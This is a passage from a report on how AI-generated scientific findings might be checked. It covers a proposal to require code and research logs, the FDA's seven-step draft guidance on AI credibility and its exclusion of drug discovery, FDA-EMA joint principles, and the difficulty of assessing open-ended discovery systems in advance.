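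Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences mainly review the finished paper and only occasionally the code. They recommend that any AI-generated paper come with its code and complete logs of the research process. This would help reviewers, but it could at most certify the record of the research rather than the discovery itself, and only for the runs the researchers chose to submit.

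The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal framework. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The guidance defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular "context of use", based on evidence. A company would follow seven steps:

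1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses PROTEUS or Kosmos to find a drug target. This is probably because any resulting drug still has to pass safety tests and clinical trials. Those trials protect patients, but they don't prevent researchers from spending years on a false lead.

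The guidance could apply to an AI-generated finding later. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's Tala Fakhouri said the guidance includes "AI-derived biomarker endpoints", meaning measures of a drug's effect that come from AI. The guidance would probably cover a trial that used an AI model's score to judge whether a drug works. It is less clear whether it would apply if an AI scientist had only suggested a protein and the trial measured it with an ordinary laboratory test.

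The guidance is not binding, and the FDA lists it as a draft on the US health department's website. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, July 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which include matching the approach to the risk and following current standards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). Newer US agency documents may be listed under "Super Intelligence", because an executive order now has agencies use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to *FDA and Super Intelligence* (2026).

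Extending the FDA's framework to discovery would not be simple, because its first step is to define the question and every later step depends on that definition. In open-ended discovery, the system selects the question during the run. A company could assess a narrower use in advance, such as ranking proteins by their link to survival in one type of cancer, by measuring how often the top-ranked proteins remain linked to survival in new patients. It could not assess in advance every explanation the system might generate.
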